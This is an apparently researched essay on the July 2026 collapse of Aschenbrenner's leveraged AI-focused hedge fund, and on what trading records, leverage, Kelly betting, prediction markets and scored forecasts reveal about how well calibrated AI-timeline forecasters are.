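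The fund had borrowed heavily, and as prices fell its banks demanded more cash. It sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. According to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), other traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting it to have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run.

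The short positions that the fund held as a hedge in July, in the memory maker Micron and in software companies, failed to offset its losses, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). Most of the AI shares that the fund favoured fell more than 30% in two weeks, while the software shares it had bet against rose by a similar amount, which added to the losses. Aschenbrenner's forecast about software companies could still prove right. The fund had also held put options, which gain value when a share falls. *Inside Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reports that a filing for the end of March showed positions worth $13.68 billion, of which $8.46 billion were put options on chip companies. It is unclear how many of these the fund still held in July.

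By Wednesday 29 July Aschenbrenner was trying to sell private holdings, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but that deal fell through. Before trading opened on Thursday, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought most of the listed portfolio at more than 10% below its market value. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen put the fund's listed shares at $16 billion, so the discount cost its investors roughly $1.6 billion.

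The timing made the sale even more expensive. 张's *拯救AI交易？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Nebius rose more than 30% from its low on Wednesday and Bloom Energy by up to 40%. The rebound came partly from strong results at Microsoft and partly from the sale itself, because traders no longer had to worry about a large forced seller. Hedgeweek's *Citadel offloads 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio* reports that by late August Citadel had sold more than 80% of what it bought.

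The losses spread well beyond the fund. The trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade (Fortune, 2026). In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading (Fortune, 2026), although such an inquiry can end without action.

### How big the fund was, and how much it borrowed

News reports put the fund's peak size at anywhere from $20 billion to $45 billion.

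| Measure | Amount | Original report | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at the peak | $45 billion | CNBC | The Decoder |
| Assets before the crisis | More than $20 billion | Financial Times | Hedgeweek |
| Listed shares | $16 billion | Reuters | Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues |
| Loss in July | About $35 billion | | The Free Press |
| Left after the sale | $10 billion | Wall Street Journal | Roytburg |

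These figures can't all describe the same thing. A fund that began the year with $4 billion and returned 439% would have had about $22 billion by the end of June without any new money, which fits the Financial Times figure in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. A 67% loss would then have left about $7 billion, while the same loss from $45 billion would have left about $15 billion. To end with $10 billion, the fund needed about $30 billion at the start of July, which would mean it took in several billion dollars of new money during 2026 and lost about $20 billion. The $35 billion figure looks like the $45 billion peak minus the $10 billion left, and the peak may include borrowed money.

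Reports of the leverage also differ. Stanciuc describes it as roughly four to one. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives three to four times and explains this as three to four borrowed dollars per dollar of capital, which would make the holdings four to five times the capital. A 67% loss would require a 22% fall in prices if the holdings were three times the capital, 17% at four times and 13% at five times.

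But most of the fund's favourite shares fell more than 30%, and a 30% loss at four times leverage would have cost it 120% of its capital. Some of its assets, such as the Anthropic stake, did not fall, and it probably sold shares as prices fell. So the four-to-one figure more likely describes the listed portfolio at some point in July than the whole fund throughout the month.

### What leverage does to growth

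If an investor buys $400 of shares with $100 of their own money and $300 of borrowed money, and prices then fall 17%, the shares are worth $332 and the investor has $32 left after subtracting the debt. The holdings are now more than ten times the investor's own money, up from four. To get back to four times, the investor has to sell $204 of shares, more than 60% of the total, while prices are falling. A fund that borrows this much can end up selling nearly everything within days.

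Leverage also reduces long-run growth even if no single fall is fatal. Suppose a share rises 20% and then falls 20%. Without borrowing, $100 becomes $96. At four times leverage the moves are +80% and −80%, and $100 becomes $36. The loss is 16 times as large, the square of four. For many small moves, the growth rate of the investor's money is roughly

Lμ − L²σ²/2

where L is the leverage, μ is the average yearly return on the shares above the cost of borrowing, and σ is their yearly volatility. Leverage multiplies the gain by L and the damage from volatility by L². The best choice is L = μ/σ².

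With μ = 15% and σ = 50%, which are plausible values for a handful of AI shares, the best L is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, meaning 60% of the money in the shares and 40% in cash. The table shows the formula's results as typical growth per year.

| Leverage | If μ is 15% | If μ is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +5% | +29% |
| 1 (no borrowing) | +3% | +45% |
| 1.2 | 0% | +52% |
| 2 | −18% | +65% |
| 4 | −75% | 0% |

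At four times leverage, shares that beat the cost of borrowing by an average of 50% a year would produce no growth. An investor would need to expect them to beat it by 100% a year for that much leverage to be the best choice. Aschenbrenner may well have expected returns of that size, and chip shares did even better in the first half of 2026. But investors can't measure expected returns in advance, though they can estimate volatility fairly easily from past prices. An investor who overestimates returns will borrow too much, and strong recent gains encourage that mistake.

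Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion, applied to shares, gives the best L in the formula. With a μ of 15%, four times leverage is nearly seven times the Kelly amount, so his joke understated the leverage.

### The fund against a chip index

Investors could have bet on the same boom without borrowing. The Philadelphia semiconductor index roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and its peak at the end of June, then fell nearly 20%, according to 张. The index was therefore up about 60% by the end of July, compared with about 80% for the fund, but the fund's fall was more than three times as deep.

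A moderately leveraged index investor would have done better than the fund. Before borrowing costs, and assuming volatility of 50%, someone who held twice their own money in the index and adjusted the position daily would have had about 3.5 times their money at the end of June. They would then have lost about 37% in July, leaving about 2.2 times their money. Most of the fund's gain in 2026 could therefore have come from a rising sector and borrowed money rather than skill at choosing companies.

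The fund's earlier record is harder to explain that way. The index rose by roughly two thirds over the last nine months of 2025, while the fund more than tripled investors' money. From April 2025 to the end of July 2026, the fund returned about 6.2 times the original stake and the index about 2.6 times. Choosing memory and data-centre companies ahead of other investors may explain much of this gap, as may leverage, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

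The fund's own results may also have been slightly worse before April 2025. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1,000% since launch, which The Free Press quotes, fits the later returns only if the fund lost about 14% in its first few months.

### The autumn and the November letter

The fund lost 67% in July and 65% over the whole quarter to 30 September, which implies that it gained about 6% in August and September. It made that gain without borrowing.

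The 88.5% gain for the year runs only to that date, so it excludes a second sell-off in AI shares in October. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that at the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, along with call options on Nebius, SanDisk and Bloom Energy. In October, shares in SharonAI fell 58%, Nebius 35% and the data-centre company IREN 41%.

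If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them in October, or 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. The American filing covered $1.58 billion of holdings. If all of them had halved in value, the gain for the year would have dropped from 88.5% to about 74%. The actual gain could be lower, because the filing leaves out foreign shares, or higher, because the fund may have sold before the fall and its Anthropic stake may have risen.

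Before Anthropic's stock-market listing in late 2026, the fund's estimated $5 billion of Anthropic shares made up as much as half of its remaining assets. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), the investment had risen about 14.8-fold since early 2025. A $5 billion stake would then have cost about $340 million, more than either estimate of the fund's starting capital, so the fund probably bought part of it later at higher prices. The listed portfolio did not survive July, but the Anthropic stake did because private shares have no daily price that could trigger a margin call. Aschenbrenner had tried to sell $3.5 billion of the stake, so its survival was not entirely planned.

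On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter with bolder forecasts than before. In Dina (2026), in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*, the headline prediction is full superintelligence in 2028. 凤凰网 lists several forecasts with earlier dates:

- Claude, Anthropic's AI, will automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November.
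- An AI researcher better than any human will exist by the end of 2027.
- By then OpenAI and Anthropic will together earn more than $1 trillion a year, about seven times what they earn now.

He supports the last figure by noting that 50,000 business customers paying $20 million each would be enough to reach it. Most professional investors expect Anthropic to earn between $120 billion and $200 billion a year by the end of 2027, so it should soon be clear whose forecast was closer. The automation forecast has weaker support, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the curve behind it is an assumption and not a fit to data. He also has a personal interest in the outcome, because the fund gains if other investors come to share his view of Anthropic, and his wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to its chief executive.

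The fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. It still holds options, on which it can lose no more than it paid. It has grown from eight employees in June to about 30 and is hiring a chief risk officer. In the letter, the fund describes its new principle as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", Dina reports from the Wall Street Journal.

It is unclear how long the caution will last. According to Hedgeweek, the Financial Times reported a few days before the letter that Aschenbrenner had discussed a relaunch with brokers, including a return to borrowing and a possible fundraising in 2027. In the letter, he says he expects to sell short again and possibly to borrow at lower levels. JPMorgan has withdrawn its lending, and Jefferies had turned the fund down before the crash because of concerns about its hedging.

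### How the essay's forecasts turned out

The essay's forecasts should be assessed separately from Aschenbrenner's fund, because starting the fund didn't affect their accuracy. Varun quotes a *New Yorker* article by Stephen Witt that lists four of them, on spending, spying, software and PhD-level ability, and concludes that all have occurred. The table adds others from the essay.

| Forecast made in June 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
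|---|---|
| AI outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks | Right for many tasks, including some research mathematics |
| AI investment of about $500 billion a year around 2026 | Right, or slightly low |
| By 2027, spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget | Close, with a year to go |
| Chinese spies target AI companies | Right, by Witt's account |
| Software companies struggle as AI automates their work | Partly right, though their shares rebounded in July |
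| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence by the end of the decade | Not yet due; he now expects it in 2028 |

Witt's verdict on spending is a little generous. The big technology companies spend about 2% of US output on data centres, roughly $600 billion a year, while defence takes about 3%. Witt also chose forecasts that had come true, which makes the essay look better than a complete list would. Even so, few investors in June 2024 expected AI spending to reach this level so soon, and the forecast that mattered most for the fund, a huge expansion in chips and data centres, was right.

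The central forecast has not yet been resolved. In his letter, Aschenbrenner expects an AI researcher better than any human at the end of 2027, so any delay would make his essay's date wrong. Either way, the fund's returns up to 2026 depended on spending by AI companies, which would have spent much the same if superintelligence were fifteen years away.

### Portfolios proposed on forums

Some people who discuss AI timelines online have published dated investment ideas that can be checked. The best-known example is *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a dialogue posted in November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI risk. Its participants included Oliver Habryka, who heads the forum, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former trader. Much of the discussion was about chip companies and the best way to take on extra risk.

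Nvidia's shares roughly quadrupled between the day of the dialogue and the end of 2025. The Philadelphia semiconductor index roughly doubled over the same period and gained about another 60% by the end of July 2026, so an investor who bought it in November 2023 would have had about 3.3 times the original money. Both investments beat the American market by a wide margin without borrowing.

The table compares this with the other dated cases. The periods differ, so it doesn't rank the ideas.

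| Investment | Period | Profit per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short sale of long-dated inflation-linked Treasuries | January 2023 to August 2026 | $23 |
| Nvidia shares | November 2023 to December 2025 | About $310 |
| Chip index | November 2023 to July 2026 | About $230 |
| Situational Awareness | April 2025 to September 2026 | $553 |

The bond trade was the most direct bet on transformative AI, and it earned the least. The other trades were bets on a boom in spending. Someone who expected AI to be only a very successful product could have made them too, so their success is weak evidence about which AI timeline is right.

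Forum writers who wanted more risk than ordinary shares offer, but without margin calls, have often suggested long-dated call options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a chip index stands at 100, its volatility is 50% and safe bonds pay 4%. Under the standard pricing formula, a two-year option to buy the index at 150 costs about 17. If the index is at 200 when the option expires, the option pays 50, about three times its cost. At 300, it pays 150, nearly nine times its cost.

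The option holder can't lose more than 17, and a crash doesn't force a sale. Situational Awareness would have kept its positions in July if it had built them from options bought with its own money. But if the index rises 50% in two years, the option expires worthless while an ordinary shareholder makes a 50% profit. The option also expires worthless if the index triples a month after the expiry date. A call option therefore suits an investor who is more confident than the market about dates as well as direction, and AI timelines tend to be least reliable about dates.

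Options also become expensive when investors expect large moves. At a volatility of 35%, the same option would cost about 9, roughly half as much. An investor who buys after a boom has made prices more volatile pays a price that already reflects much of the expected movement.

### FTX's Anthropic shares

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX made one of the best AI investments on record but had to sell it after going bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. FTX collapsed that November, and in 2024 the lawyers managing its remaining assets sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors.

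The FTX estate's sale of its Anthropic shares made a profit of about 170% on the original investment. But the shares were worth more in early 2025 than the estate had received for them, and Situational Awareness's stake in Anthropic has since risen about 14.8-fold in value. With the same increase, the shares FTX sold would now be worth at least $20 billion.

The estate's managers had no reason to gamble on an AI company with money that creditors were owed, and selling was probably the right decision at the time. The case still resembles Situational Awareness in one respect. In both, the investor picked an asset that later recovered or soared, and debts to other people decided when to sell it. (Aschenbrenner had worked for FTX's charitable fund, and left before the collapse.)

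The comparison also shows how much a private stake depends on access. Ordinary investors could not have bought Anthropic shares in 2022 or early 2025, however good their forecasts. By the time the company listed, the price reflected much of its success. Shortly before the listing, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Hedgeweek. To double their money, a buyer at that price needs the company to reach $2.8 trillion, a far higher valuation than Situational Awareness needed for the same gain on its early 2025 investment.

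### Winners publish

These cases come from people whose bets became public, usually because the bets made money. In another well-known case, from outside AI, the cryptographer Wei Dai bought options shortly before the Covid crash of early 2020 that would gain if American shares fell, and described the trade and its large profit on the forum LessWrong. Other readers of the forum presumably placed similar bets on forecasts that failed, or bought too late, and most of them had little reason to write about it.

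Suppose 50 people each make a bet with a 10% chance of returning ten times the stake and a 90% chance of losing it all. The bet breaks even on average. About five people win, and if only they write about it, readers see five investors who each turned a forecast into ten times their stake. Readers can't tell from these accounts that about 45 others lost their stakes.

Fund managers have a stronger incentive than forum users to publicise good results, because investors pay them to manage money. Aschenbrenner cited the 439% figure when he invited investors to add money, while the fund's shares were already falling. Press coverage adds to the bias. Goldman's profile and the *New Yorker* article appeared because of the returns or the size of the crash. A fund that acted on the same AI timeline, borrowed nothing and matched the chip index would have made its investors a great deal of money, but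 few outsiders would have heard of it.

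## What a trading record shows about a forecaster's calibration

A trading profit is good evidence that a forecaster is well calibrated only if the forecaster made many separate bets on questions with clear answers and sized them by a known rule. Traders in prediction markets can meet those conditions, but funds that trade on AI timelines rarely do. Even a sincere forecaster may also have good reasons to hold a portfolio that doesn't match the forecast.

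Trades still deserve attention because they cost money to fake. Someone who stakes their savings on a 90% forecast loses them if it fails, while anyone can publish the same forecast for free, and few readers will remember it if it's wrong.

### When profit measures accuracy exactly

Consider a trader in a yes-or-no market who always stakes the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that each bet multiplies the trader's wealth by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, where p is the trader's probability and m the market price. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so

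gain in log wealth = trader's log score − market's log score

With a price of 0.30 and a belief of 50%, the trader's wealth is multiplied by 1.67 if the event happens, a log gain of 0.5108. If it doesn't, the trader keeps 71% of their wealth, a log loss of 0.3365. If the true probability is 50%, the expected log growth is 0.5 × 0.5108 − 0.5 × 0.3365, or 0.087 per bet. If it is the market's 30%, the expected log growth is −0.082 per bet.

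Traders' shares of the money also change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The two equally rich traders from the earlier example put an event at 50% and 10%, which made the price $0.30. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with 83% of their combined money and the second with 17%. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely to have the right probability should now think it 83% likely that the first does.

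A full-Kelly trader who has turned $100 into $2,000 has produced evidence of 20 to 1 in favour of their own probabilities over the market's. This takes about 34 independent bets on average if the trader correctly puts the chance at 50% each time and the price is always 0.30, and more than 500 if the chance is 35%.

### When better forecasters earn less

Without a known rule for sizing bets, a less accurate forecaster can earn more than a more accurate one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a paper on AI forecasters, gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance and the market price is 0.50. One forecaster puts the chance at 45% and another at 90%. The table shows each forecaster's Brier score and what each would earn by betting. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

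| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected profit on one contract | Typical growth per Kelly bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.26 | −$0.10 | −2.5% |
| 90% | 0.33 | +$0.10 | −25% |

The forecaster who said 90% is further from the truth but on the right side of the price, so a one-contract bet makes money. Kelly sizing reverses the result, because a trader who believes 90% stakes 80% of their wealth and loses that stake too often.

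Even with Kelly sizing, a forecaster who has a better Brier score than the market can expect to lose money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes. The market gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, the forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster's Brier score is slightly better than the market's, but a Kelly bettor using this forecast expects to lose 28 cents of every dollar, because the log score heavily penalises giving 4% to the most likely outcome.

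Gu and colleagues prove that every sound scoring rule corresponds to its own way of sizing bets. For the Brier score, the trader buys or sells each contract in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. This would make money in this example. Readers can therefore treat a profit as a score only if they know which sizing rule the trader used.

Profit and accuracy agreed better in a real election. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared forecasters of the 2024 American elections by Brier score and by the profit an investor would have made by trading on their probabilities. For the national presidential race and the battleground states, both measures ranked prediction exchanges first, bookmakers second and poll-based models last. None of the poll-based models would have made money against the exchange Kalshi in the presidential contests.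 But in the Senate races, where models and prices mostly agreed, returns were close to zero and gave little evidence of anyone's skill. All of these races took place on one day and shared many polling errors, so they amount to only a few independent tests.

Profit tests whether a forecaster knows more than the market, which a calibration score can miss. A forecaster who copies the market price will look about as well calibrated as the market but will never make money. *The copier line* analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, so forecasters who reliably beat the price are rare.

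### Why a share is not a bet on a date

Unlike a prediction-market contract, a share has no specified event, date or payout. The buyer's decision also depends on beliefs about profits, competition and interest rates, so an observer who sees only the purchase can't isolate the buyer's belief about AI.

Buying a share reveals little about the buyer's AI timeline. The share in the earlier example breaks even at a joint probability of about 9%. With the same 70% chance that profits rise and 40% chance that the company captures them, buying makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of AI arriving on time at 32% or more. If the buyer thinks the company's chance of capture is 80%, a 16% chance of AI arriving on time is enough. People with very different timelines can therefore own the same share and earn the same return.

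### How long a record has to be

The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk. It is a fund's average yearly return above safe government bills, divided by the volatility of that return. The usual test of whether an average differs from zero is the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its margin of error. For a fund's returns this works out as

t = Sharpe ratio × √years

Statisticians often treat a t of 2 as the minimum for ruling out luck. Luck alone produces a t that high about one time in 40. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach it. The same arithmetic applies to returns above a benchmark, with the average and volatility both measured relative to it. The table assumes that returns follow a normal distribution.

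| True Sharpe ratio | Years to reach t = 2 | Chance of being behind after one year | Chance of being behind after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 40% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31% | 13% |
| 1 | 4 | 16% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | Almost none |

More frequent data, such as daily prices, improve the estimate of volatility, but the precision of the estimated average return depends on how many years the record covers. Leverage raises the average return and the volatility in the same proportion, so it doesn't make skill easier to detect. A fivefold gain with borrowed money is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a fivefold gain without it.

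Gu and colleagues gave an AI forecasting agent real money to trade on Kalshi for 26 days, and it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 3.35. If that ratio is annualized, the t-statistic is only about 0.9, too low to rule out luck. They present the result as a check that their betting method survives real trading costs, which is a fair use of so short a test.

The formula also overrates funds exposed to rare, large losses. A strategy that earns a steady profit but has a 5% chance each year of losing everything has a 60% chance of ten good years in a row.

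Owning more companies that depend on the same theme adds little diversification. If each pair of shares in a portfolio has a correlation of 0.6, holding 20 of them reduces risk only as much as 1.6 independent shares would, and holding 100 only as much as 1.7. A fund of AI suppliers therefore falls far short of the 34 independent bets that the Kelly example required, however many companies it owns.

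Selection weakens the evidence further. Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will have a t-statistic above 2 at any given time, and outsiders usually hear about those results.

### Skill or the wrong comparison

Every test of a manager's skill is also a test of the model that defines a normal return. If a fund earns more than the model predicts, either the manager has skill or the model leaves out a risk that earns investors a higher return. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and more data on the fund alone cannot solve it.

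Whether a year of trading looks skilled can depend on the benchmark. Suppose bills pay 4%, the market returns 14%, and a fund of chip shares with a β of 1.5 returns 30%. The normal return for that β is 4 + 1.5 × 10, or 19%, so the fund's alpha is 11 points. But if an index of chip companies returned 35% and the fund moved one for one with it, the fund's alpha against that index is minus 5 points.

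Choosing a benchmark is especially awkward for someone trading on an AI timeline. If the forecast led a fund to buy chip shares, subtracting the chip index's return removes the effect of the forecast being tested and leaves only the effect of choosing particular companies. Comparing the fund with the whole market includes the forecast, but then the test covers only one theme over one period. Prediction markets mostly avoid this problem because a contract's fair price is roughly the probability of the event.

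### What one good year should change

Bayes' law shows how far a single result should move an observer's opinion. Suppose that calibrated forecasters beat the market in 60% of years and other forecasters in 45%. These figures are illustrative, and the true gap may be smaller. An observer who begins with a 50% belief that a particular forecaster is calibrated should move after one winning year to

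(0.60 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50) = 57%

| Record | Belief that the forecaster is calibrated |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One win | 57% |
| One loss | 42% |
| Five wins in a row | 81% |
| Six wins and four losses | 61% |

A calibrated forecaster should expect six wins in ten years, but that record raises an observer's probability that the forecaster is calibrated by only 11 points. At that rate, reaching 95% would take about 65 years. If the observer starts at 10% instead, because only one forecaster in ten is calibrated, a single win raises the probability to 13%.

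A very large gain can be evidence that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Overconfident people borrow more and concentrate their bets more, so they have more very large gains and losses. If 2% of calibrated forecasters and 5% of overconfident ones would make five times their money in a year, an observer who sees such a gain should lower a 50% belief that the forecaster is calibrated to 29%.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

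Some people look at a forecaster's positions rather than profits, because they think a portfolio reveals what its owner really believes. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only in a severe crash, and keep the rest of their money in shares. Few of them do, and Cowen suspects that deep down they don't expect things to go so badly.

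Cowen gives little weight to the fact that many people worried about AI own AI shares. A buyer can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return, so owning the shares reveals little about the buyer's beliefs. A bet against the market with options loses money if the pessimist is wrong. Some object that nobody can collect winnings after extinction, but Cowen replies that many of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the options would pay off.

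The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a smaller risk that it kills everyone. Shorting the market would lose money in the first case and be useless in the second. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety has been mostly bullish, such as to buy Nvidia. He argues that worriers and enthusiasts both expect AI to be transformative, and that the investor who disagrees with them is the one who thinks AI is a bubble. He concedes it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts an essay from the blog Model Thinking that reaches a similar conclusion under the heading "The end times portfolio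 is long".

The challenge applies to people who think a crash is likely enough to make put options worth buying. Under the standard pricing formula, with volatility of 30% and safe bonds paying 4%, a one-year put option that pays if a share index falls by more than 40% costs about $0.29 per $100 of shares. If the index halves, the option pays $10, which would turn Cowen's $10,000 into about $340,000. Judged purely as a bet on the index halving, the option is worth buying if the chance of that is above about 3% a year. The table assumes that only some catastrophes come after a crash that gives investors time to collect.

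| Chance of catastrophe | Share that a crash precedes | Yearly chance of a payout | Good bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 20 years | Half | 0.25% | No |
| 50% within 20 years | Half | 1.25% | No |
| 50% within 5 years | One in ten | 1% | No |
| 50% within 5 years | Half | 5% | Yes |

Someone can therefore sincerely believe there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within 20 years and still have good reason not to buy the options. Cowen's challenge is much stronger against people who expect visible disasters within a few years. Money is more valuable after a crash, so insurance can be worth more than its average payout, but sellers usually charge more for protection against extreme falls than the simple formula implies.

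Pessimists do have a short position that fits their forecast better, the bet against long-dated government bonds that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2023.

### Mission hedging

Other people hold AI shares as a mission hedge, which has little to do with the odds. Mission hedging means owning assets that rise in the situations where the investor's money would do the most good. A donor who funds AI safety research might buy shares that would rise sharply if AI arrives fast, because they think their money would be far more useful then.

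Suppose AI shares triple if AI comes fast and halve if it comes slowly, while a donor's other investments stay level either way. As a purely financial bet, AI shares break even at a 20% chance of fast AI. Now suppose each dollar does five times as much good in the fast case. At a 10% chance of fast AI, the donor expects to lose a quarter of the money put into AI shares, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. But the expected good from each dollar in AI shares is 0.1 × 3 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.95, compared with 1.4 from the other investments. The donor should buy AI shares at any chance of fast AI above about 5%.

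Buying Nvidia shares reveals almost nothing about such a donor's AI timeline. A loss on the shares does not show that the donor misjudged the odds, just as never claiming on fire insurance does not show that a homeowner misjudged the risk of fire.

The hedge can reduce long-run growth. If AI shares have the same average yearly return as the market but volatility of 30% instead of 15%, their typical growth is about 3.4 percentage points a year lower, and the gap compounds over decades. The argument also depends on which outcome makes money most useful. A donor who thinks that safety research will be short of funds after an AI crash, and that the extra time will make the research more valuable, should hold assets that do well when AI shares fall.

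### Betting other people's money

A fund manager's trades reveal less about what the manager believes than an individual's trades do, because the manager keeps part of the gains and bears few of the losses. Hedge funds commonly charge about 20% of profits. If a $1 billion fund makes a bet with equal chances of gaining 80% and losing 90%, it loses $50 million on average. But the manager collects $160 million if the bet wins and pays nothing if it loses, so the manager gains $80 million on average and the investors lose $130 million. A manager might therefore make this bet even while expecting it to lose money for the fund.

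Managers who invest much of their own wealth in the fund have better incentives, and a ruinous loss can end a career. In this example, though, a manager who owned a tenth of the fund would lose an average of only about $5 million on that stake, far less than the expected fee.

Corporate spending on AI has similar problems when used as evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe technology companies' huge investments as an implicit forecast that AI will be transformative. They add that the biggest spenders are often the companies making the boldest claims, so the spending doesn't independently confirm those claims. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, even if its managers think transformative AI is unlikely.

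### Forecasts scored directly

Scoring forecasts against outcomes avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a set of events a 70% chance, but only 55% of them happen. About 37 independent questions are enough to detect that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance, and they can all resolve within a year. By the same standard, it takes 16 years of returns to distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero.

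Todd's October 2026 scorecard shows how much more a list of forecasts can reveal than an investment return. Its first two rows cover tests of mathematics and programming. The third covers the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Question | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September |
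| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task | 6 hours | Past 3 hours in April, on track |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

Todd could also work out what caused his errors, which he could not have done from a trading loss alone. He had set his forecasts halfway between a fast recent trend and a slower old one, and progress followed the fast trend. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

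On the scorecard, Todd was too cautious about AI's abilities, but the only forecast he thinks may prove too optimistic is revenue, which matters most to share prices. So good calibration on test scores wouldn't guarantee good calibration on the question a trade depends on.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of computer use was 60%, against an actual score of 72.6%, and forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. They erred towards caution, but by much less than Todd did on FrontierMath.

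A record without probabilities can't show calibration. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That would be excellent calibration if the writers had thought each forecast about 50% likely, and serious overconfidence if they had thought each one 80% likely. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a better format because it gives probabilities. For each of five areas, including video games and mathematics, its writer named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the writer is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. But ten forecasts are few, and a forecaster whose "80%" events really happen half the time would still get four or more out of five 19% of the time.

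Metaculus has the longer record. Sarma and colleagues report that its combined forecasts have been well calibrated on resolved questions. But most of those questions were short-term and precisely worded, and good calibration on them may not carry over to the arrival of AGI. The site's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A calibrated forecaster should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a shift of about 37 years in six suggests that the early forecasts were much too late. In an older analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

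### Bets with dated terms

A public bet puts money at risk, as a trade does, but can be scored as clearly as a forecast. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet the AI critic Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One of the tasks is writing a Pulitzer-quality book. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, Marcus gives $2,000. At those odds, the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he puts the chance of winning above about 91%. Unlike a purchase of Nvidia shares, the bet specifies an event, a date and a minimum probability.

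A pessimist can't collect on a bet after extinction, but the other bettor can pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. For Yudkowsky this is a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. A person who could otherwise borrow at 2% would accept only if they put the chance of extinction above about 35%, but someone with credit-card debt might accept without fearing extinction.

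Small public bets are also weak evidence of calibration. The stakes are tiny relative to the reputations involved, so people may accept bad odds for the publicity. And a single bet, even with perfect terms, gives only one outcome to judge by.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A trader who wants others to learn from their trading record would have to publish a few things before the outcome is known. The examples in the table are invented.

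| Item | Example | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Dated probabilities | 40% that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn over $400 billion a year by December 2027 | Whether the forecasts are calibrated |
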